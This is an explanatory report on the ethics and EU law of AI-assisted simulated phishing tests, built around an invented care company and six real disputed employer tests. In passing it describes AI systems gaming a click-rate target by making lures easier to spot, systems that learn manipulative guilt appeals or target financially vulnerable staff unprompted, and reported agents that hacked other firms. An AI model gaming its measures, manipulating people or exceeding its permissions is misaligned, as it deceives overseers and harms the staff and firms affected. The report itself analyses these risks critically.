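All these trials used emails written by people or taken from standard libraries. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI-written emails with other kinds on 101 participants. Arbitrary phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails that AI produced without help each got 54 per cent, and AI emails with some human involvement got 56 per cent.

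The experiment shows that AI phishing had become much more effective than a generic scam. It can't show that AI and experts were equally good, because with roughly 25 people per group, one could have been 20 percentage points better without the difference being distinguishable from chance. Models have improved greatly since, but it is less certain that newer ones get many more clicks, because the 2024 emails already fooled about half of their recipients.

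AI also makes good phishing messages cheap. *Devising and Detecting Phishing (2023)* puts an attacker's cost at $0.25 for ordinary phishing with a language model and $0.34 for fully automated, personalised phishing. At those prices, criminals have little reason to send everyone the same poorly written message.

Defenders can use AI too. Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, detected well over 90 per cent of phishing emails with few false alarms, including some that people had thought harmless. AI can also write personalised lessons. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing (2026)* describes a pilot in which 51 students took a 25-question quiz, most after half an hour's training with either an AI system or a commercial product. But a quiz is a poor test of how people respond to phishing when they are busy and have a full inbox.

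### Do better attacks call for more realistic tests?

Security teams can argue that staff need practice against the attacks they will face. If criminals now send fluent, personalised emails, a test full of spelling mistakes doesn't prepare staff for them and gives the company false confidence. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* similarly concludes that better attacks make security training more important.

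The argument is strong as a case for realistic measurement. A company can't find out how many of its staff would fall for an AI-written email by asking them, and an announced test would mostly measure how they behave when warned. But the company doesn't have to test everyone or keep their names. A random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the click rate to within about five percentage points, and the company could then explain the result to all 2,000 staff.

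The argument is much weaker as a case for training, because a greater threat makes effective training more valuable but doesn't make this training effective. In the hospital trial, the choice of lure changed the click rate by 29 percentage points, while the training changed it by 1.7. Better lures may also make the usual lesson less useful, since it teaches people to look for faults that AI-written emails may not contain. For the same reason, Rozema and Davis doubt that NIST's scale will remain a good guide to how hard phishing emails are to spot.

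There is also little sign that falling for a particular bait protects people against it. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on one email made people more likely to click on the next, especially when the two used similar means of persuasion. This counts against the idea that a fake bonus email from the security team will prepare Ruth for one from a criminal, though the effect also varied with the kind of appeal.

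If a well-made email can fool half of the people who receive it, the company should assume that someone will click. Ho and colleagues recommend physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Both can protect an employee who believes the email. Labels on suspicious messages also help. In the 15-month trial, staff whose fake emails carried no warning label took the dangerous action 2,994 times, compared with 998 times in an equally large group that saw a short label. This effect was far larger than that of any training page, but the company put the labels only on its own tests, so some staff may have learned to associate them with an exercise.

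Staff can help catch attacks too. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about a tenth of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes. Over the last five months of the study, reports of real attacks would have let the company identify 252 large phishing campaigns. One employee's report can protect colleagues who would have clicked, and a company can provide the button without deceiving anyone.

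The choice of measure matters more when AI runs the tests. An agent like KnowBe4's already chooses whom to test and with what kind of attack. If a company told such an agent to maximise clicks, the agent would probably find lures like the bonus. If the company rewarded it for lowering the click rate, the agent could make the emails easier to spot. Neither result would show whether staff were any safer.

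### What the bonus email could achieve

If the care company already sends clear advice about phishing, adding a fake email might prevent another 60 passwords from being stolen among 2,000 staff in a real attack a few weeks later, going by the Dutch figures. That benefit is worth having, because a single stolen password can let an attacker in. But the estimate is uncertain, and the benefit could be smaller for staff who have already been through many tests. The ten-minute lesson that follows Ruth's mistake probably adds little, and she may well close it at once.

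This benefit doesn't depend on promising money. The Dutch ministry's first fake email offered a way to recover a lost password. Rozema and Davis's firm excluded distressing stories, such as family emergencies, and 15 per cent of staff still fell for its hard emails. None of these trials compared how much people learn from a false bonus and from a dull request to update an account, so the security team has no evidence that the €500 improves the lesson.

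## When do simulated phishing attacks wrong the staff they test?

Ruth's bonus email is invented, but real employers have sent very similar ones. Most of them later apologised, usually for the story in the email and not for testing their staff. Security teams can accept that distinction and carry on with milder emails. Anyone who objects to employers lying to their staff at all will think the employers should have apologised for the deception itself.

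### Six disputed tests

On 23 September 2020 Tribune Publishing, which owned the *Chicago Tribune* and other American newspapers, sent its staff a simulated phishing email promising "targeted bonuses" of $5,000 to $10,000. The email attributed the bonuses to the company's "ongoing efforts to cut our costs". Poynter (2020) reported that in April the company had permanently cut the pay of non-union staff earning $67,000 or more by 2 to 10 per cent, and that twelve days later it told most of those earning $40,000 to $67,000 to take three weeks of furlough. People who clicked on the bonus link saw a page that began "Oops!", according to Vice's *Tribune Publishing out evils itself with phishing email promising bonuses*.

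Tribune said it had fallen victim to phishing attacks before and wanted to simulate them, according to CBS News' *Tribune workers got an email dangling a bonus*. It apologised for the topic of the test, which it called "misleading and insensitive". In a joint letter that NewsGuild (2020) published, nine newsroom unions complained that national journalists were reporting the apology before any of the unions had heard it from the company. They asked Tribune not to make the people who had clicked take training.

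Less than three months later, the web-hosting company GoDaddy emailed its staff an offer of a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in a form by that Friday. Two days later, according to The Copper Courier, the company's security chief told about 500 people that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake a course. GoDaddy had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees that year while reporting record customer growth. It apologised to staff who found the email insensitive, according to Fox Business' *GoDaddy tests employees with phishing email promising Christmas bonuses*.

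In Britain, West Midlands Trains used the pandemic as the theme of a phishing test. On 21 April 2021 it emailed staff to thank them for a hard year and offer them a one-off payment. The rail union TSSA published the email in *Anger over shocking Covid bonus stunt at West Midlands Trains*, and pointed out that one of the company's workers had died of Covid-19. The union wanted an apology and a real bonus for everyone. It said about 2,500 people received the email, whereas Gahir (2021), in *Cynical and shocking*, says more than 400.

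The University of California, Santa Cruz, instead ran a test that frightened people. On Sunday 18 August 2024 its security team sent employees an email with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus", which said a colleague had caught the virus after visiting South Africa. The campus health centre corrected the claim the same day in *Phishing email with misleading health information* (UC Santa Cruz, 2024). On Monday, according to the local news site Lookout, the university's head of information security apologised for causing panic and for spreading harmful information about South Africa.

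Employers were still making the same mistake in 2026. On 16 June the health authority of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador sent thousands of nurses, doctors and other workers a simulated phishing email that offered an extra paid day off as thanks for their work on a new computer system. The nurses' union said the authority had made its members work overtime and denied them leave before the system's launch. *These workers thought they were getting an extra day off* (Barry, 2026) quotes a worker who "teared up" at the email, clicked, and was "left feeling foolish". The test marked each click as a "fail" (SC Media, *Canadian healthcare organization apologizes for insensitive phishing test*, 2026). The authority apologised and promised to finish an investigation within two weeks. More than two months later it still had no findings to share, but said that the exercise had "good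 intentions" (Fagan, *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing Exercise*, 2026).

At the end of September, the owners of the New York Knicks basketball team tested some office staff with a phishing email offering a personalised championship ring, of the kind American teams hand out after winning a title. Those who clicked had to attend a cybersecurity class, according to ABC News' *Knicks ownership says it used employee championship rings email as phishing bait* (2026). The company first called the choice of lure "an unfortunate mistake". It later apologised to employees and fans, but maintained that testing staff "was not a mistake", according to WFTV's *Knicks championship ring email used as part of simulated phishing attack* (2026).

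### Why use a cruel lure?

Criminals have no reason to avoid painful subjects, as Sjouwerman (2020) points out in *Tribune Publishing apologizes for fake bonus offer in phishing-simulation email*. He was writing as the head of KnowBe4, the firm whose platform Tribune used. KnowBe4 turns real attacks into test emails by removing the harmful parts, and keeps a category of templates labelled "controversial". KnowBe4's *Hijacked by Hype* describes criminals who use fake employee perks to steal company logins.

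Stolen logins can lead to severe damage. The Knicks' owners said that hackers had recently extorted money from them with a login stolen by phishing. In Newfoundland, a ransomware group used a stolen password in 2021 to get into the health system's computers, took some offline for months and copied patients' information. A patient there might reasonably think that avoiding another attack was worth disappointing a few nurses.

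A security team can go further and argue that sparing people's feelings puts them in danger. Staff are least careful when an email offers something they badly want. If the company tests them only with dull emails, it won't learn how they respond to tempting ones, and a carer who has never been tested with a fake bonus offer may fall for a criminal's and lose her wages. On this argument, the employer should send her the fake offer, even though it will disappoint her, to protect her from later theft.

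Forrester's *Rotten Phish Spoils Employee Experience* argues that attackers have no obligation to treat employees with respect, but the people who run a company's security training do. That is true, but it doesn't answer a security team that sees the test as a way of looking after its staff. A better answer to that team is that a lure can be effective without being cruel. Forrester suggests a lure that asks people to check their holiday balance, and an email about holiday policy caught nearly a third of recipients in Ho and colleagues' hospital trial. Even a lure about holidays might hurt staff whose employer keeps refusing them leave, but it would hardly bother most workforces.

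The security team also has to show that people learn more from falling for a bonus scam than from seeing one. *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024) reports that the Ebola email was "based on a real incident", which is a good reason to show staff the original with a warning attached. Some employers have yet to take simpler precautions. In a survey of security professionals reported in *‘The gap was not the awareness’* (Sataua, 2026), 44 per cent said an AI-driven phishing attack had got through in the past year, yet nearly a quarter said multi-factor login, which asks for more than a password, was optional at their company.

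### What staff object to

The most general complaint is that the employer lied. Um (2024) argues in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* that people have a right not to be deceived, and that deception can violate it even when it doesn't change what they do. A carer who believes the bonus email but never clicks would still have a complaint. So would someone who believes a false notice about her email account, even if the account hardly matters to her. This objection applies to every simulation, so it can't explain why bonus emails cause so much more anger than password resets.

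Exploiting hardship explains part of the difference. A promise of money works best on people who need it, and Tribune had helped create that need by cutting pay. In Newfoundland, the union complained that the employer had denied nurses leave and then used a day off as bait. A criminal who sent the same email would exploit a hardship he hadn't caused.

People who are not in need can also resent a false hope. The Knicks' office staff didn't depend on a championship ring, but some presumably felt proud that the team had thought of them. How much this hurts depends on what the email promises and how long people believe it. Tribune's staff learned the truth as soon as they clicked, while GoDaddy's staff didn't learn it for two days. The Ebola email caused fear, but the objection is much the same, because the university provoked a strong emotion that the facts didn't warrant.

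Another complaint is that extra training, which employers describe as help, looks like a penalty when only the people who click have to take it. Tribune's unions treated it as one. The penalty also isn't very fair, because whether someone clicks depends heavily on which test she happens to get.

Finally, staff may stop believing real messages. The Santa Cruz security chief admitted that his team's email could undermine trust in public health warnings, which is worrying because the university might one day have to send one. The tests are meant to make staff somewhat less trusting, because employers want them to check who sent an email, but employers also want staff to believe real messages from the payroll office. After its test, West Midlands Trains told staff that an email urging them to act quickly to get a benefit was probably a hoax, and that they would never miss anything by ignoring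 a link at work. If Ruth followed that advice, she would delete her employer's pension reminders, which contain a link and a genuine monthly deadline.

### Is a test manipulation at all?

A security team might argue that a phishing test isn't manipulation because it aims to improve people's judgement, whereas manipulation makes it worse. Teachers set trick questions for the same reason, and that is not usually called manipulation.

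But pupils know they are sitting a test. Ruth thinks she is claiming €500, and she types in her password because of that belief. On nearly every account, a lie is manipulation if the target's decision depends on it. Any improvement in Ruth's judgement comes afterwards, from learning that she was lied to.

The team is trying to get staff to click, even if it says it hopes nobody will, just as a locksmith testing a customer's lock tries to open it even if he hopes it holds. West Midlands Trains told its staff that its email was "designed by our IT team to entice you to click". So the team's hope may not excuse it, even for someone who thinks that a manipulator must intend the victim to make a mistake. Embedded training gives a team another reason to want clicks, because it uses Ruth's mistake to teach her.

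The test is therefore still manipulation, though its good aim may justify it. The security team has to show that its lie does enough good, and that it couldn't do the same good more honestly.

### The rules for researchers who deceive people

Um reproduces the four conditions that the American Psychological Association's ethics code sets for deceiving research participants. The study must be valuable enough to justify the deception. There must be no feasible honest method that would work equally well. The researchers must not expect the study to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain the deception to participants, preferably as soon as each person's part is over and at the latest by the end of the research, and let them withdraw their data.

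The code binds psychologists, not security departments, but its conditions are a sensible test for anyone who deceives people for a good purpose. Staff may gain from a phishing test, while research often does nothing for its participants, and this favours employers. But a volunteer can leave a laboratory much more easily than Ruth can leave her job, which counts against them.

Researchers who run phishing trials have interpreted these duties in different ways. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month trial, staff knew that their company ran tests, but nobody asked them to consent to the study or explained it to them afterwards. For their later Swiss trial, they obtained a waiver of consent, sent participants a full explanation at the end and gave them 60 days to opt out. Baillon and colleagues' Dutch experiment involved more than 10,000 people. They explained it to everyone the day after the final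 fake email and assured staff that giving away their details would have no consequences. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a trial at a Norwegian hospital, reports both debriefing and informed consent. Given the size of the Dutch experiment, an employer with 2,000 staff can hardly say that telling everyone is impractical.

Um doubts that debriefing can make up for a planned deception, because it tells people the truth too late for them to refuse. Planning to apologise is no better, because someone who plans the apology in advance has already decided that the deception is worth it. Um thinks planned compensation can even be insulting, since it treats the wrong as something that a payment cancels.

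The employers in the six cases don't seem to have planned their apologies, and Tribune said it never meant to offend anyone. But by 2026 security teams had nearly six years of news reports to learn from, which makes it harder to excuse the fake day off as an oversight. Um's point about compensation doesn't count against the unions that wanted employers to honour their promises. A company that pays a bonus it never meant to pay makes its false promise true, which is better than offering a token sum for the inconvenience.

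### Is a line in the handbook consent?

The care company discloses in its handbook that it runs phishing tests. Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a guide to deception in research, describes a similar practice called forewarning, in which volunteers learn that a study may involve deception but get no details until the debriefing. Volunteers who dislike the idea can decline to take part, but Ruth can't, so the company informs her without asking her permission.

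The information is also very general. The bioethicists Dave Wendler and Franklin Miller recommend telling participants that researchers have misdescribed "certain aspects" of a study, and that an independent panel has checked the account of its risks. Um calls this approach promising but too vague, and suggests naming the domain in which deception may occur. Poker players, for example, agree to let others bluff about their cards but not hide a card up a sleeve.

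An employer could also tell staff that tests imitate parcel deliveries, shared documents and account updates, and never concern pay, leave, jobs, health or family. This would give staff no more reason to trust emails about pay, though security teams will worry that they would trust them all. Suppose Ruth gets sixteen emails about pay in a year, of which twelve are genuine, three come from criminals and one is a test. If the security team stops sending the test, three of the remaining fifteen still come from criminals. She might become somewhat less cautious because she no longer fears failing a test. The company could make up for that by telling staff that it never asks them to log in through a link to receive money, and by keeping to that rule.

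Employers can also find out what staff would accept before they deceive anyone. *Principle E* describes giving a full account of the deception to people who will not be in the study, then asking whether they would agree to take part. If more than perhaps 5 per cent would refuse, it advises against going ahead. This is better than the small pilot Sjouwerman recommends, because a pilot deceives the people in it. If the care company described the bonus email to 100 carers, more than five would very probably object.

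A poll showing that most staff don't mind being tested wouldn't settle whether the tests wrong the few who do, as Um points out about research participants. A staff council's agreement has the same limitation, but it is still worth much more than a sentence in the handbook because the council can refuse.

### The bonus email, one change at a time

Ruth's email meets the research code's condition about value, because a single stolen password could expose residents' medical records, but it fails the condition about honest alternatives. Honest advice produced most of the benefit in the Dutch experiment. A fake email may add some protection, but the company has no evidence that the email must promise money to do so.

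Distress is harder to judge. Most people would not call losing an imaginary €500 severe emotional distress, and a lenient committee might allow it. But the company knows what its carers earn and that Christmas is coming, so it can expect some of them to make plans for the money before Friday.

Debriefing works well for Ruth, who learns the truth as soon as she enters her password, but not for a colleague who believes the email, puts off responding and misses the deadline. Nobody tells her it was a test, so she may think she lost €500 by being slow.

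The email therefore wrongs the staff, including those who never click. The table shows what happens if the company changes only one feature.

| Change | Complaint it answers | What is still wrong | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff are well paid | Exploiting hardship | False hope; doubts about real pay emails | No |
| Everyone learns the truth that day | Lasting false beliefs | False hope, though a shorter one | No |
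| The company records no names | Fear of a penalty | Everything about the lure | No |
| The handbook says tests may concern pay | Some of the surprise | Staff cannot refuse | Only if their representatives freely agreed |
| The company pays everyone €500 | False hope | A smaller lie about the login page | Probably, for €1 million |
| The email asks staff to update an account | Hardship, false hope, most of the lost trust | A lie about something minor | Yes |
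| The email says that it is a drill | Deception, and with it the rest | Very little | Yes |

The announced drill can still use the bonus story. Staff can study the bait that criminals use and practise reporting it without anyone believing they will get a bonus. Ruth's email is wrong because it combines a painful subject with a lie.

The fake account update still deceives people, so it needs a justification, though a modest gain in security is probably enough to justify such a small lie. The company would do better to tell everyone the same day that it was a test. The test would stop being acceptable if managers began to discipline people for clicking.

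A security team might want to send the bonus email only to measure how many staff would fall for that kind of lure. No other lure can measure this, so the condition about alternatives is easier to meet, particularly if the team tests a small sample, keeps no names and explains everything within hours. But the company has to need the figure. If it ought to issue security keys whether 15 or 30 per cent of staff would click, it can do so without running the test.

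### When the system writes a different lure for each person

Each of the six employers sent one story to a whole group, but an AI system can choose a story for each person, using whatever data the employer gives it.

In *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research*, Ruohonen, Koskinen and colleagues (2025) consider an imaginary university that tests its staff with simulated phishing. The university first tells staff about the campaign, then sends them ordinary fake phishing emails and anonymises the results. The researchers judge this ethical by its consequences, the duties involved and the character it shows. The university then trains a language model on the staff's own correspondence to write personalised lures. The researchers still judge the consequences acceptable, since the university learns how vulnerable it is, but they no longer judge the test ethical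 by the other two standards, mainly because the university used staff emails without consent and treated staff as means.

Ruohonen and colleagues think the university could easily have fixed the problems and should probably have obtained informed consent. Consent is less of a remedy at the care company, where staff may not feel free to refuse. Ruth gave her employer her children's details for its records and her parental leave. If the system uses those details to offer her a fake childcare grant, it uses information she disclosed in confidence to deceive her, and the company would have to tell her this in an honest debriefing.

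Tailoring also makes it harder for anyone to stop a cruel email. The organisation in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) has a committee of "trusted agents" who review and approve the templates before each campaign, to reduce the psychological impact. In Newfoundland, the chief executive admitted that the one email his organisation sent had not had all the required checks. No committee can read 2,000 individual emails with much care. A system optimised for clicks will also tend to identify who is short of money or worried about a relative, even if nobody instructed it to.

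Tailoring the lure to each employee makes the results less fair and more sensitive. A manager can't sensibly compare one person's failure with a colleague's success if each faced the lure most likely to fool them. The log also records what each employee finds hard to resist. A criminal who stole it could use it to work out how to approach Ruth, and so could the software that sends her shift offers, if it had access.

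An employer can get most of the realism by tailoring emails to jobs rather than individuals. Accounts staff could receive a fake invoice, and care home managers could receive a fake request to share a document. The AI system could draft a dozen such emails from a list of permitted subjects, without access to personnel files. The security team and a staff representative could then read every email before it was sent.

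## What does EU law forbid, and what does it leave alone?

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the closest EU law comes to a general ban on manipulation. It bans the use of AI systems to manipulate people, but only when this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An employer whose messages do less harm may still break other laws, though some of the most useful ones protect customers and not staff.

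A regulator has to establish four things. Someone must have supplied or used an AI system. The system must have used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The aim or effect of those techniques must have been material distortion, the Act's term for appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Finally, their resulting behaviour must have caused, or been reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

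The fullest official account of these conditions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them.

The care company uses an AI system in all three cases, which makes it a deployer, the EU's term for an operator. The ban also applies to providers, including those that sell general-purpose systems. The Commission expects providers to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and expects deployers not to bypass those safeguards.

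### Which techniques count

The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness, as when a video flashes an image too briefly to notice. Few workplace messages work this way. But the Commission's examples include misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. At a stretch, that describes a text that says colleagues are short-handed but leaves out the agency worker.

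Purposefully manipulative techniques are more relevant to Ruth. The European Commission describes them as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or situations that make them easier to sway. Examples include a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to an individual, and one that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The shift offers that reach Ruth late in the evening rely on timing in much the same way.

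According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the explanatory note to the ban, the ban covers hidden influence and also techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. It could therefore apply to a guilt trip that Ruth sees through, which would be excluded if lawmakers had defined manipulation as hidden influence. However, "cannot resist" is a demanding standard, and the company would argue that Ruth is able to refuse.

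Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The bonus email does this, and so does "Only two places left for Sunday". The pension line about getting €40 by Friday is harder to classify because it is true. For such cases the Commission looks to consumer law, where the Court of Justice has accepted that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. The €40 line seems to mislead in this way.

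The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The Commission says such persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives people accurate and relevant information, is open about what the system is for and leaves them able to judge for themselves. A plain pension reminder clearly fits this description, but Ruth's version, with its question about her children, is doubtful. It contains nothing false, but it uses her family details to appeal to her, and nobody has explained to her where that appeal came from.

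### Does anyone have to intend it?

The European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that manipulate people even if no human intended it. It therefore rejects the defence that the word "purposefully" seems to offer the care company, where nobody chose to make carers feel guilty. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or training may reinforce them because they earn approval. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

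The company's lawyers could still argue that an unwanted effect can breach Article 5 only if somebody chose the technique on purpose, and a court could agree. Article 5 refers to the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, but those words describe the distortion, not the technique. Recital 29 adds that nobody need intend to cause significant harm, but intending harm is different from intending to manipulate. The Commission also wants the bans interpreted narrowly, which helps the argument.

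The better reply is that the system's own objective can count as the purpose. Under the Act's definition, an AI system may pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed. The shift system keeps sending guilt texts because they lead employees to accept more shifts, so their use is hardly incidental. I think this reply should succeed, but neither side can be sure until the Court of Justice rules.

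### When behaviour is materially distorted

The distortion must be substantial. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour. Ruth doesn't know that a system chooses her messages. If regulators applied this standard strictly, almost any undisclosed AI-written appeal would leave its target uninformed, so they will presumably treat it as one consideration among several.

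As in consumer law, regulators only have to prove that the technique was likely to change people's minds, not that it changed a particular person's mind. They normally consider the average member of the group that the system targeted, but the Commission lets them consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception matters for the shift offers, since an average carer might easily resist a text that the system sent to Ruth because she is not average.

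The company's own records could be strong evidence. In the invented trial, the guilt offer got 87 acceptances and the honest offer got 60. If the two groups were alike, at least 27 of the 87, or about three in ten, would have turned down the honest offer. This shows that the guilt offer changed decisions, but not that it impaired them, since a message can also raise acceptances by giving people a good reason to accept. The regulator would need further evidence of impairment, such as the missing fact about the agency worker or the survey of carers' regrets.

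The bonus email is a simpler case, since Ruth types in her password only because she believes a lie. The misleading pension line also distorts some decisions, although most people who respond to it would have joined anyway.

### Harm, and what caused it

The harm condition decides all three cases. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the European Commission considers its severity, duration and reversibility, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not significant. Losing one Sunday, for which Ruth receives her normal pay, is almost certainly not significant either.

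Repetition can make harm significant, because Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time. A carer who gives in thirty times in a year and becomes ill with exhaustion has suffered significant harm. Spreading the harm across the workforce is legally safer for the company, because the Commission considers the number of people affected but also wants the effect on each person to be material and significant. A company that gets 2,000 carers to give up one Sunday each may therefore comply with Article 5, while one that gets a single carer to give up forty may breach it.

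The harm can also fall on someone other than the target. Suppose a carer accepts so many extra shifts that she is too tired to concentrate and gives a resident the wrong medicine. If the resident is badly hurt, the regulator does not have to show that the carer was harmed too. This seems the most likely way for the shift offers to break Article 5.

The regulator must then connect the harm to the technique, though a plausible link is enough. Much depends on whether the provider or operator could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. If a carer becomes depressed because of a divorce that the company knows nothing about, the company is not responsible. But a company that draws up the rota can easily foresee that extra shifts will tire people. A company can't defend itself by leaving the system's logs unread, because the test is what it could reasonably have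 foreseen.

Manipulation that benefits its target is normally lawful under Article 5. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may find quitting unpleasant, but the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. On the same reasoning, Article 5 does not prohibit the pension reminders, even with the misleading deadline. A colleague who should have paid off his debts first may lose a little, but he can leave the scheme at any time. Article 5 does not settle whether the company wronged him or Ruth by misleading them.

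### Does a cruel phishing test stay lawful?

The European Commission lists AI-enabled "security training and other learning simulations that mimic phishing attempts" among its examples of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. It accepts that these simulations may use purposefully manipulative techniques without people's awareness, and that they distort behaviour. The ban does not cover them because they do so "temporarily for beneficial training and awareness raising purposes", and without significant harm.

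The passage is an example, not an exemption, since the Commission calls all its examples indicative and wants regulators to assess each case on its facts. The passage also doesn't mention the subject of the email, so a false bonus can qualify as easily as a false account update. Ruth is disappointed, but she learns the truth as soon as she enters her password, and few regulators would call losing a €500 bonus that never existed significant harm. None of the six employers whose tests caused public disputes was in the EU. If they had been, and had used AI to write the emails, most would probably have been within the law.

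A cruel lure can lose this protection if people act on it. Suppose the company waits two weeks before revealing the test, and a carer who expects the bonus takes out an expensive loan that she can't repay. Her loss could be significant, and the lie caused the decision that led to it. A company that dismisses people for clicking also differs from the Commission's example, because it uses the test to punish staff, and losing a job is a serious financial harm.

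Shock and grief are harder to fit into the ban. A system with access to sickness records might email a carer with a history of self-harm to say she has lost her job. If she then hurts herself, the case for a breach is strong. If she is only distressed, the company could argue that the distress came from reading the email, not from anything it led her to do. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the bans, gives this argument some support. It concludes that systems that make sexual deepfakes fall outside Article 5(1)(a) because they don't manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour, however much the victims suffer.

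| Condition | Pension reminder | Shift offers | Bonus email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | Yes for the €40 line; arguable for the question about children | Probably | Yes |
| Material distortion | For those whom it misleads | Probably | Yes |
| Significant harm | No | Only if extra shifts make a carer ill or endanger a resident | Rarely |
| Breach of Article 5(1)(a) | No | Probably not, as described | Almost certainly not |

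### Vulnerable staff and emotion recognition

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these groups are already less able to protect themselves, and accepts that a harm that is minor for most people can be significant for them.

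The ban probably doesn't cover carers merely because they are low-paid. The Commission has in mind people in extreme poverty, members of ethnic or religious minorities, and people in temporary situations such as unemployment, serious debt or insecure migration status. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely. The ban could still matter at the care company. The system might detect that carers whose residence permits depend on their jobs almost never refuse a shift, and start sending them the most insistent offers. If managers knew this, could see that it was likely to exhaust those carers and did nothing, they would find it hard to argue that the system was only following the data.

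Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, whether or not they cause harm. The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. So a scheduling agent that phones Ruth and detects guilt in her voice breaks the ban even if she turns the shift down, but it could detect the same guilt in the wording of her texts without breaking it. The Commission also doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. Its example is a system that warns tired drivers to rest, but the same reading seems to let an agent listen for tiredness and offer Ruth the shift when she sounds tired.

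### The first months of enforcement

The bans had applied for eighteen months when enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. A deployer like the care company normally answers to its national authority, even when the AI Office supervises its provider. If Ruth complained about a shift offer, two regulators might therefore have to examine the same message.

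Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to a national authority. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, it is the lower of the two (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026). Authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days. The care company, with 2,000 staff, is too large for the small-business rule. If its turnover were €90 million, 7 per cent would be €6.3 million, so its maximum fine would be €35 million. The actual fine would depend on the gravity of the breach and could be far lower.

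National authorities were slow to get ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March, seven months after the deadline for appointing national contact points, the Commission's list included them for only eight of the 27 member states. Denmark has moved faster. In September its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices.

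The best-known case so far concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not messages to staff (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

In its May 2026 review, the European Commission left the ban on manipulation unchanged. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because nobody yet had much experience of applying it. Slightly more than 10 per cent of the 547 organisations and individuals who answered a public consultation proposed new bans. Several raised dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to steer people into choices they didn't mean to make. The Commission thinks existing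 bans cover the most harmful dark patterns, but it will monitor such patterns and how national authorities decide when a financial harm is significant.

The review did find a gap in the law on sexual deepfakes, and lawmakers soon filled it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The regulation doesn't change the rules on manipulation, vulnerability or emotion recognition at work.

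### Is the harm threshold too high?

The size of the fines is a good argument for a narrow ban. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and it would be unfair to expose a company to a €35 million penalty because a manager's text counts as manipulation under one theory but not another. Significant harm is easier to recognise, and without that threshold the ban might also reach charity appeals, advertisements and much of what managers say when they are short of staff. The European Commission also argues for interpreting the bans narrowly, because they interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

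These are good reasons to reserve the heaviest fines for serious cases, but they don't justify leaving lesser manipulation unpunished. Lawmakers could have attached a smaller penalty to it, as they did for breaches of the Act's transparency rules, where the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

The threshold also fits badly with the ban's purpose, which the Commission says is to protect dignity and autonomy from systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools for achieving certain ends". A system can treat people that way without leaving them worse off. When the misleading deadline gets Ruth to join a good pension scheme, she loses some control over her decision but gains financially, and under a test based on harm, only the gain counts. Similarly, a company that optimises its messages can affect thousands of decisions a month while each person loses too little for the ban to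 apply.

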